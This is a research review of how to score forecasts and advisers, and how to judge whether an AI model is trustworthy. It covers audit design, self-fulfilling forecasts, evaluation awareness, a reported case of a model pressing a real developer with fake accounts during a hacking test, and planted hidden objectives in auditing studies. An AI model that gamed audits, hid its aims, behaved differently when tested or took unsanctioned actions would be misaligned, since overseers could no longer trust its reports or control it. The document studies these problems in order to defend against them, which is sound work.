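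OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, provides evidence on whether skill carries over to other subjects and longer horizons. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 52,000 short-answer questions generated from news, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

The reward in equation 4 gives a model little incentive to attempt answers that are unlikely to be right. If the model honestly reports its chance $p$ of being right, its expected reward is only $p^2$, so moving from no chance to a 10% chance adds just 0.01. A model trained with this reward alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding another point for each right answer raised the gain to 0.11, and such answers fell to about 4%.

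The finished model was better calibrated on three sets of factual and scientific questions unrelated to forecasting. Transfer between types of forecasting question was less reliable. In an earlier experiment, training only on short-answer questions did not improve performance on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the researchers included both types.

Chandak and colleagues also tested the model on the coherence checks that Paleka and colleagues had built from questions resolving by 2028. Its violations fell by 44% when measured by the profit a bettor could make from them, and by 19% on a statistical measure. The training had not targeted coherence, so this is a case of transfer. But coherent forecasts can still be biased, so it isn't yet evidence of better forecasts for 2028.

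### Models that know nothing after 1930

Researchers can test forecasts over several decades without waiting for the outcomes, by training a model only on old text and asking it about later events. The main example in Evans's *Vintage Large Language Models* is a model trained on text up to 2019. Researchers could ask it how the pandemic would develop as early evidence came in, and compare ways of turning such a model into a good forecaster. They could ask a model with a much earlier cutoff about the next 50 or 90 years, using questions whose answers are now known.

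Researchers could test the same-skill premise directly by training many models in different ways, picking the ones that are best calibrated on events one year after their training cutoff, and checking whether they are also best calibrated on events 50 years after it. Nobody has reported such an experiment.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. It is the largest model of this kind that they describe in *Introducing talkie*. They measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* were to the model, using the logarithmic score divided by each text's length. Surprise increased after the cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

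This result doesn't measure forecasting skill or calibration. The model may assign a low probability to a description of a moon landing because the event seemed unlikely in 1930, or because the text contains unfamiliar names and words. Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasting improves with model size and worsens as the horizon lengthens.

Leakage is the most serious obstacle. An earlier version of talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such information can come from misdated documents or from modern introductions to old books. Even a little can be mistaken for foresight. Suppose a model has no information about 100 later events and gives each a probability of 50%, for a Brier score of 0.25. If its training data included the outcomes of 20 of them and it gives those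 outcomes a probability of 100%, its score improves to 0.20 without any forecasting skill.

The training text is also limited in quality and quantity. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine scans of old documents learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. They estimate they could collect over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far behind current systems. They also used modern Claude models to teach talkie to hold conversations, which may have influenced its answers.

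Good text is easier to find for more recent cutoffs. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and saved a version for each month from 2013 to 2024. These models came close to ordinary models of similar size on several language tests. The researchers also used them to choose investments, but did not test long-range forecasts. Comparing the monthly versions could show how forecasts change as news arrives, though the longest possible horizon is currently about 13 years.

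Better data would not remove every problem. Researchers who write questions today know what happened, and may ask a 1930 model about a world war only because there was one. Turtel and colleagues avoid this in *Future-as-Label* by generating questions only from news before the cutoff, and researchers could do the same with old newspapers. A thousand questions about 1945 would also provide much less evidence than a thousand independent questions, because most of the answers would depend on the course of the same war. And if a small model proved well calibrated over 50 years, researchers would also have to assume that this calibration carries over to a much larger modern model.

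### Testing the substitutes for an outcome

As with the judges, researchers needed known outcomes to test the substitutes for outcomes, so using these methods on questions that never resolve means assuming that their performance transfers. Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on quantities that became known within a month. Paleka and colleagues compared coherence with accuracy on questions that resolved by August 2024. Athey and colleagues tested their surrogate index on nine years of employment records.

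A few mathematical results avoid this problem. Repairing an incoherent set of forecasts improves its total Brier score whatever the outcomes, though often only slightly. The proofs that peer-prediction methods reward honesty also apply to unresolved questions, but only if their assumptions, such as judges making independent errors, hold there. Checking those assumptions usually requires outcomes.

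Forecasters have weaker grounds than engineers for extrapolating from observed cases to unobserved ones, even if all science extrapolates this way. Engineers trust calculations for a bridge that nobody has built yet because they have well-tested theories of why bridges stand and can test the materials under the loads they expect. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how calibration changes with the forecast horizon, and the questions that resolve differ systematically from those that don't.

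Measuring calibration at several horizons helps, but we still have to extrapolate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster's calibration error is 3 points at one year and 5 points at five years. At least two patterns fit these measurements exactly. If the error grows by the same amount each year, it will be 40 points at 75 years. If it grows by the same amount each time the horizon becomes five times as long, it will be about 8 points.

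Results from longer-range questions would narrow the possibilities. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030, which will extend its record from three years to about eight. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The institute plans to check whether people who were accurate over the first few years are also accurate over eight, and whether the best forecasters over the longer period hold different views about existential risk.

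## Options not taken, and checking a random sample

An official who rejects a policy, or a developer who shelves an AI model, never sees what the other choice would have led to. They can sometimes learn this by making part of the decision at random.

### Two calibrated forecasts and a misleading difference

Karger and colleagues warn against estimating a mask mandate's effect by asking how many people will die if the government passes one and how many if it doesn't. Governments tend to act when an outbreak is already severe, which can badly distort the difference between the two answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mild and severe outbreaks are equally likely and that a mandate always cuts deaths by 20%.

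| | Mild outbreak | Severe outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without a mandate | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 80,000 | 320,000 |
| Chance that a mandate passes | 10% | 80% |

If a mandate passes, the outbreak is severe 89% of the time, so the right forecast is about 293,000 deaths. If no mandate passes, the right forecast is about 155,000. Someone who subtracts one from the other will conclude that the mandate causes 139,000 deaths, when it actually prevents 50,000 on average.

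Karger and colleagues' wording assumes that the government adopts the policy immediately, so the right answer is 200,000 deaths. Comparing this with a forecast that rules the mandate out (250,000 deaths) shows the full effect, 50,000 lives saved. An ordinary forecast of 217,000 deaths includes the 45% chance that a mandate passes anyway, so comparing with it would show only 17,000 lives saved.

Karger and colleagues could score these forecasts only against other forecasters' answers. If the government instead decided by tossing a coin, however severe the outbreak was, the right answers to the two original questions would be 200,000 and 250,000, and one of the two forecasts would resolve.

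### Making a good option look bad

People can answer dishonestly even when a question is well worded. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) imagine a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever is forecast to be more likely to make a profit. The company pays advisers for improving on the current forecast, but it can score only the forecast for the option it chooses.

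| | Current forecast of a profit | Adviser's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 67% | 33% |
| Wind | 40% | 40% |

An honest adviser lowers the solar forecast by 33 points, to 33%. The company then chooses wind, and the adviser earns nothing because they haven't improved the wind forecast. If the adviser also falsely claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, and the adviser can expect to improve the Brier score by 0.11, the square of the correction. The company ends up with the worse investment, and nobody tests the claim about wind.

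Advisers can also improve their scores by steering people towards options that are easier to predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example with two options, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with 25%. If the adviser reports these chances honestly, the client picks the first option, and the adviser's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the adviser gives the first option only a 20% chance, the client picks the second, and the expected score improves to 0.19.

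This adviser would have a perfectly calibrated record, since every forecast anyone can check is honest. Hudson (2025) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that an AI adviser could learn the same habit without anyone intending it, if developers keep the models that score best.

### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues' repair is to choose every option with some positive probability and divide the score by that probability. Let $\pi_a$ be the chance of choosing option $a$, and $s_a$ the adviser's expected score if the company chooses it. The adviser's total expected payment is

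$$\text{(1)}\quad \sum_a \pi_a\,\frac{s_a}{\pi_a}=\sum_a s_a.$$

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser gains nothing by influencing the choice. Suppose the company follows the forecasts 90% of the time and takes the other option 10% of the time. These are the contributions to the adviser's expected payment:

| | Honest adviser | Adviser who calls wind hopeless |
|---|---|---|
| From solar | 0.1 × (0.11 / 0.1) = 0.11 | 0.9 × (0.11 / 0.9) = 0.11 |
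| From wind | 0 | 0.1 × (−0.16 / 0.1) = −0.16 |
| Total | 0.11 | −0.05 |

The lie now costs money because the company sometimes tests it. Chen and colleagues prove that a market with several advisers also needs such tests. If an option has no chance of being chosen, an adviser's beliefs about it don't affect the expected payment for any report, so the same report is best whatever the adviser believes.

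To keep the adviser honest, the company must sometimes take the worse option. Here that lowers its chance of a profit only from 40% to 39.3%, but the loss could be enormous if the other option were dangerous. The payments also become large and rare. The honest adviser gets nothing 90% of the time, and otherwise wins or loses 3.33, ten times the unweighted amount. If the company took the less favoured option only 1% of the time, the adviser would win or lose 33.3. An adviser who dislikes risk may refuse such a contract, and the proof assumes advisers who don't mind risk.

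*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, shows how to fit the lottery to a budget by setting each option's minimum chance to the largest possible unweighted payment divided by the budget. If that payment is $1,000 and the budget is $50,000, every option needs at least a 2% chance. Chen, Kash and colleagues also admit that a manager who deliberately risks hiring the slower of two developers is "simply not credible". An AI developer's promise to deploy, with 2% probability, a model that its adviser called dangerous would be even less credible, and keeping the promise would be reckless.

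Some designs avoid the lottery. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) has people report on borrowers at the same time, without seeing one another's reports. Nobody knows who will get the loan, and this uncertainty serves the same purpose as the lottery. A client can also ask a single adviser for a recommendation and pay a share of the resulting profit, but the client then learns no probabilities for the rejected options.

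Hudson's solution is to give each of two advisers its own score minus the other's. In the example with chances of 50% and 25%, two honest advisers expect a difference of zero whichever option the client picks, so neither gains if the client picks the one that is easier to predict. If one adviser gives the first option only 20%, a client who goes by the more favourable forecast for each option will still choose it, and the dishonest adviser's expected score will be 0.09 lower than the honest one's. The main proof assumes that both advisers know the true probabilities. Two copies of a model with the same mistaken belief about a rejected option would not be penalised for it.

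### When only some cases have outcomes

Judges who set bail, like the parole board in Cain's case, see outcomes only for the people they release. They never learn whether a defendant they detained would have appeared for trial. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can distort a calibration check even when everyone is honest.

Suppose a risk tool gives each of 200 defendants a 30% chance of failing to appear. Judges release 100 of them, and 15 of those fail to appear. That 15% rate could be lower than the rate for the whole group if the judges used information that the tool lacked to pick the more reliable defendants. So it doesn't establish that the tool's estimate was twice the true rate. Depending on what the other 100 would have done, the true rate for all 200 could be anywhere from 7.5% to 57.5%.

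Now suppose the court releases 20 of the other 100 at random, and nine fail to appear. Each of the 20 represents five people, so an estimated 45 of the 100 would fail to appear. Adding the original 15 gives 60 out of 200, or 30%, as the tool predicted. The weighting is the same as in equation 1. With only 20 people sampled, the 30% estimate has a standard error of about five percentage points.

Courts may refuse to release defendants at random. If cases are assigned to judges at random, differences between judges provide some of the same information, because lenient judges release defendants whom strict ones would have jailed. This helps only with borderline cases, since it provides no outcomes for defendants whom every judge would jail. A developer has the same problem with models that every assessor would reject. It can run some of them in a restricted setting, which is much safer than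 deploying them, but it will learn only how they behave under restrictions.

### Auditing a random share

Audits usually do less harm than lotteries over decisions, because nobody has to act on bad advice. They suit questions that have an answer but take a lot of work to answer, such as whether a piece of code contains a security flaw. An organisation can investigate a random 5% of cases thoroughly and multiply those scores by 20, which gives the same expected score as investigating every case.

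If every case has the same chance of an audit, honest reporting is already the best strategy, and the multiplication only restores the size of the stakes. The multiplication is essential when the chances differ. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students will neglect questions the assistant is unlikely to mark, unless those questions count for correspondingly more.

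Suppose an organisation audits 20% of the claims that an assessor rates below 90%, but only 1% of those rated higher. The assessor is 70% sure of a claim:

| Report | Chance of an audit | Expected penalty, unweighted | Expected penalty, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 0.042 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 1% | 0.003 | 0.27 |

Without weighting, the assessor can avoid most of the penalty by exaggerating. Many organisations would find this audit plan natural because it focuses on the doubtful cases.

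Checking whatever a report flags as important can be just as harmful. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied reports in which a model rates how much each part of a question influenced its answer. An auditor tests a rating by changing that part several times and counting how often the answer changes. With only three tests, even an honest rating usually differs from the measured frequency. If the true influence is 50%, an honest rating receives an average penalty of 0.083, while a rating of zero is not audited and so receives no penalty.

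A simulated agent that maximised its score rated 36.9% of the influential parts at zero when audits were proportional to its ratings. Adding a bonus for each part it reported made it exaggerate the influence of parts that had none. The agent was always honest when audits did not depend on its ratings. Reserving 10% of the audit budget for checks that ignored the ratings made it honest about 98% of the time, without increasing the budget.

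Five commercial language models responded similarly when researchers showed them the expected payoff of each possible report. They mostly hid the influences under proportional audits and mostly told the truth under independent ones. The effect was much weaker when the models had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rules. This is only mildly reassuring, because training on such scores could teach a model the strategy even if it never works out the payoffs.

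### How many checks

Audits can also measure calibration. Let $p$ be the actual rate and $d$ its distance from the stated rate. A simple rule is to take enough cases for that distance to equal two standard errors:

$$\text{(2)}\quad n=\frac{4\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

To tell 80% accuracy from a stated 90%, this gives 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1², or 64 checks. To tell a 2% failure rate from a stated 1%, it gives 784, or about 800. The table shows how well these samples work if the organisation raises an alarm at a fixed number of errors:

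| | 90% stated, 80% actual | 1% stated, 2% actual |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 64 | 800 |
| Errors expected if the stated rate is right | 6.4 | 8 |
| Errors expected at the actual rate | 12.8 | 16 |
| Errors needed for an alarm | 11 | 13 |
| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 6% |
| Chance of catching the problem | 76% | 81% |

A random sample of 64 claims is about as informative when drawn from a million claims as from a thousand. But the organisation needs a separate sample for each confidence level and each group of cases it cares about. Also, 64 answers from one conversation may all contain the same mistake.

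Rare failures take many more checks to measure. Distinguishing a true failure rate of 0.2% from a stated rate of 0.1% takes about 8,000 checks. Even if auditors find no failures, they need about 3,000 checks to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Auditors' mistakes also matter more when failures are rare. If they wrongly report a failure in 2% of sound cases, a true failure rate of 1% will look like about 3%.

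### Forecasts that change what they predict

Random checks can also help when a forecast affects its own outcome. Hudson's example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be right for these patients, because a forecast of 70% or less leaves the risk at 90%, and a higher one triggers the care that lowers it to 20%. The forecast with the best expected Brier score is 70%, so the patient doesn't get the extra care.

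Boeken and colleagues recommend forecasting the outcome of each possible response separately. In this example, the correct forecasts are a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it, whatever the hospital does. But the hospital still observes only the outcome of the response it chooses, so the forecaster again has an incentive to lie. Honest forecasts lead to extra care and an expected Brier score of 0.16. By claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the forecaster can prevent it and improve the expected score to 0.09.

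Other forecasts make themselves come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely. In their formula, a published forecast $q$ makes the actual probability

$$\text{(3)}\quad f(q)=q-1.5\,(q-0.1)(q-0.6)(q-0.9).$$

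| Published forecast | Actual probability of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

Three forecasts (10%, 60% and 90%) are accurate once people have read them, but none gets the best score. The AI scores best by announcing that a run is certain, because the announcement makes a run very likely and therefore easy to predict.

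Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under broad conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate for any smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a special rule can make the error as small as the organisers like, but the stakes then vary enormously from one probability to another. With three or more outcomes, no rule can do this. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a model of yes-or-no forecasts and also finds that strictly proper scores fail to deter manipulation, but that a simple class of other rules does deter it.

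Developers can instead retrain the AI repeatedly on the outcomes of its previous forecasts, without rewarding it for changing those outcomes. In the bank example, this leads to an accurate forecast, but which one depends on the AI's first forecast. An AI that first says 50% ends up at 10%, and one that first says 70% ends up at 90%, because its forecasts make a bank run that likely.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes scoring an AI only on answers that nobody has read. For a small random share of questions, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. For the rest, the AI gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people see its answer. Influencing readers can't improve its score, so its best answer is a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. For the hospital patient, that forecast is 90%. A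 doctor who reads it can order extra care and prove it wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that a warning should allow this.

The answers people read may be badly calibrated to what actually happens. In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, and publishing a forecast raised the company's profits. A company that would have made 6 without publicity made 7.8 when people read a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. Users therefore have to read each answer as a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw it.

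The method also requires a real test whenever the system hides an answer. If the question is whether a treatment works, somebody has to give the treatment and record the result. People also can't put the same question to a second AI after the first one's answer is hidden, because the first might then predict the effects of the second answer. In *problems with counterfactual oracles*, an online discussion of the design, one participant objects that the design is safe only if the AI cares about nothing beyond its reward for the current question, which may be hard to ensure.

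### Which oversight judgments can be audited

An audit requires an answer that someone can establish, even if doing so takes effort, and enough similar cases to sample. Much routine AI oversight meets both conditions.

| Judgment | What random checks can reveal |
|---|---|
| This code change has no security flaw | The error rate, as far as experts can find the flaws |
| This record of an AI's actions contains no misconduct | The rate of missed misconduct, if the checks include records that raised no suspicion |
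| This rejected model would have been safe | How such models behave in a restricted trial |
| This rejected rule would have prevented accidents | The average effect, if many places can adopt it by lottery |
| This model has no hidden aim | Little, unless a deeper investigation can settle the question |
| AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 | Nothing before the outcome |

The decision to deploy the most capable model yet built fails the second condition, because there is only one such model. An organisation could audit thousands of an assessor's smaller judgments about the model, such as whether particular answers were deceptive, and learn how far to trust the assessor on those. Relying on the assessor's final verdict would still mean assuming that the assessor is as well calibrated on that verdict as on the smaller judgments.

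## Assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy

An assessor who calls a new model trustworthy is predicting how it will act in situations nobody has tested. Good behaviour so far can't prove that prediction, because a deceptive model could have behaved the same way.

Failures can also be too rare to show up in tests. A model that does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of passing a thousand tests. Over a million tasks, it will do something harmful about 100 times.

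### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in a model before testing it, and a trustworthy model would pass the tests 99% of the time. How far a pass should raise the assessor's confidence depends on $g$, the chance that an untrustworthy model would pass too:

$$\text{(1)}\quad \Pr(\text{trustworthy}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.9\times0.99}{0.9\times0.99+0.1\,g}$$

| Chance that an untrustworthy model passes | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
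|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.9% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 94.7% | 15.3% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 47.4% |
| 99% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

If an untrustworthy model would pass 90% of the time, a clean record raises the probability that the model is trustworthy by less than one percentage point, while a failure lowers it by more than 40. To measure how often untrustworthy models pass, the assessor would need a collection of models already known to be untrustworthy.

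Running more tests helps less than it seems to, because results from the same model are not independent. Suppose there is an 8% chance that the model is careless and misbehaves in 5% of tests, and a 2% chance that it recognises tests and passes them all. For simplicity, suppose also that a trustworthy model always passes.

| Clean tests | Trustworthy | Careless | Recognises tests |
|---|---|---|---|
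| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 10 | 93.0% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 97.8% | 0.05% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 97.8% | Almost 0% | 2.2% |

After 100 tests the assessor has almost ruled out carelessness, and further tests of the same kind add nothing. An assessor who assumed that every test had a 5% chance of catching any untrustworthy model would be 99.9% confident by then. The assessor could never discover this mistake from the results, because every test would be a pass.

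### A model that suspects a test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, discusses the wider problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

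This finding is weak evidence against the model itself. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and a trustworthy model would probably notice the signs of a test too. But the finding suggests that $g$ may be high. An assessor who had assumed that $g$ was 10%, and reached 98.9% confidence after a pass, should move back towards the original 90% but has no reason to go below it.

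The finding also means that less of the record is useful. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 runs. If the runs are representative, its rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3%. But if it considered the possibility of a test in 960 of them, the other 40 show only that its rate without such suspicion is probably below about 7%. Even that bound may be too low, because the model may have suspected a test in some of those 40 runs without writing it down.

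An assessor most needs to know how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses results from the system card for Mythos 5.2, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

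Awareness of being tested could lead a model to do something harmless, such as pointing out that a scenario looks artificial, or to hold back from doing something harmful. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, so readers can't tell how much to lower their confidence. If awareness cut misbehaviour from 2% to 1%, an assessor could double the measured rate to correct for it, but if it cut misbehaviour from 20% to 1%, the same test result would be badly misleading.

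### When a failure does arrive

In 2026, AISI tested the hacking skills of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on and turned off the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

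Nine of 43 runs is 21%, and with so few runs the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. This estimate applies only to similar conditions, so it is weak evidence of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. But it does rule out the belief that such behaviour is extremely rare in every setting.

In its *System Card* (2026) for the next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic revised its confidence and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

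Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or awareness of being evaluated. Either would produce the same good results, so more passes on similar tests can't settle the disagreement. Researchers would have to build tests that the models don't recognise, or change how strongly a model suspects it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

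Testing may also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model could not have caught some recent incidents, which happened much earlier in development. A clean record for the final version therefore does not rule out earlier incidents.

### Risk ratings in words

Developers usually publish their confidence in words. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) summarised Anthropic's rating of the sabotage risk from two Claude models as "very low but not negligible". Nobody can score such a rating, even afterwards, because a year without a catastrophe is equally consistent with "low" and "very low", and a catastrophe would not strictly contradict either. Percentages would at least let readers compare one year's rating with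 the next.

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives more of the reasoning. It calls severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely" and offers four lines of support:

- experience with earlier models
- experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment
- the particular training that the new models received
- the results of the alignment assessment

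Taken one at a time, these support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Several moderately strong arguments can justify a strong conclusion, but only if they could fail independently. As an invented example, suppose the chance of hidden misalignment starts at 10% and each argument halves the odds. Four independent arguments would reduce the chance to 0.7%. If all four assumed that models behave in tests as they do elsewhere, together they might deserve no more weight than one, and the chance would be 5.3%. The company lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. This could weaken at least the first and last arguments together.

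Staff surveys are another common source of such ratings. For its February 2026 report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the lowest available answer was "<50% chance". All 16 employees could have chosen that answer even if each thought the chance was 45%, so unanimous answers would not establish that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people give any percentage.

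Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been judging a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the original question. Following up only on high answers corrects overestimates but not underestimates, even if nobody applies pressure. METR also doubted that employees are calibrated about AI's effect on their work. It agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research. It judged that the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to show that the risk was very low.

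### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A later dispute shows how wording can hide uncertainty. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

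Someone whose estimate is 1.97, with a standard deviation of 0.3, should give a 46% chance that the true figure exceeds 2. (Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce this chance.) The phrase "not yet" presents this substantial probability as a definite no. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

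This should not make an assessor much less confident that a particular model is trustworthy, because the dispute was about the pace of research. But when the developer's next report puts a figure just on the safe side of a threshold, the assessor should ask for the range. Faster progress also makes evidence outdated sooner. If models now change twice as fast, a good record from a year ago is about as relevant as a two-year-old record used to be.

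METR's own figure should also come with a range. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Brinsa reports that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised them, and that different assumptions about the benchmark data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives the headline finding as "around twice as quickly", which leaves out much of this uncertainty.

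Readers can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers' confidence therefore depends on METR's judgment, and METR has been surprised before. Its team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to the commentator Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

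A developer's control over publication can also distort the record. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. If a company blocked every critical review, a favourable one would be worthless as evidence, because readers would never see any other kind. It is somewhat reassuring that Anthropic had the same veto over METR's critical review of the staff survey and let METR publish it.

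### Faults that the experimenters planted

Researchers can measure how often an audit misses an untrustworthy model by planting a hidden objective or a secret in a model and scoring auditors on whether they find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game to test whether investigators could uncover a model's hidden aim. They trained a model to pursue high ratings from reward models, including by exploiting flaws in them, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the aim was. Three teams found it, but the fourth, the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data, did not. Later that year, Anthropic gave the same task to an automated auditor. It succeeded in 13% of its investigations, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of several investigations.

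Hit rates like these say how much a clean audit is worth. If the assessor starts at 90% and the audit never raises a false alarm, the results are as follows:

| Auditor | Hit rate | Confidence after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, working alone | 13% | 91.2% |
| Automated, with pooled findings | 42% | 93.9% |
| Human teams | 75% | 97.3% |

Four teams are far too few to estimate a hit rate. Three successes out of four fit any true rate from about 19% to 99%, which would put the assessor's confidence between 92% and 99.9%. Hit rates also don't measure the auditors' calibration. To measure that, organisers would have to mix sound models with models given a hidden aim, ask each team for the probability that each model has one, and score the answers.

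*Spilling the Beans*, by Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), included tests of a model that had no hidden objective. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ordinary jobs, such as booking flights for a group of visitors. In half the runs, the prompt also gave the model a secret objective, such as booking only with American Airlines even though it cost far more, and told the model not to reveal this objective. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

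The ordinary model always denied having a secret objective, so its denials carried no information. The researchers then trained a copy on 770 short examples in which a model answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and admits any mistake when asked. The examples did not mention secret objectives. In the same tasks, including flight booking, this copy admitted to its secret objective almost every time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret objectives detected with the share of admissions that were true, was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the ordinary model.

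Getting the details was harder. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of them, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, Li and colleagues got as many details when they gave the model an innocent cover story to use. The training made the model more honest about its objective but no less likely to pursue it.

An auditor who learned from this experiment could still be badly calibrated elsewhere, because half of the runs had a secret objective. The F1 score is roughly what would result if models with a secret objective admitted it 97% of the time and models without one falsely admitted to one 1% of the time. At those rates, an admission is 99% likely to be true when half of all models have a secret objective, but only about 50% likely when one in a hundred does. The auditor has to adjust for how common secret objectives are outside the laboratory, which nobody knows.

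### From planted faults to natural ones

Planted faults may also be unusually easy to find. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the secret was written in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat it. A model that acquired an aim during training might be unable to describe it. Even faults planted through training can affect only a small part of a model's behaviour, and an auditor may detect them for reasons unrelated to the method being tested.

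To avoid this, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) used models that already concealed information. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The Qwen3 models often make false claims about these subjects but sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the information. The researchers chose 90 questions that Qwen3 tended to get wrong and compiled more than 1,500 correct facts from an uncensored model.

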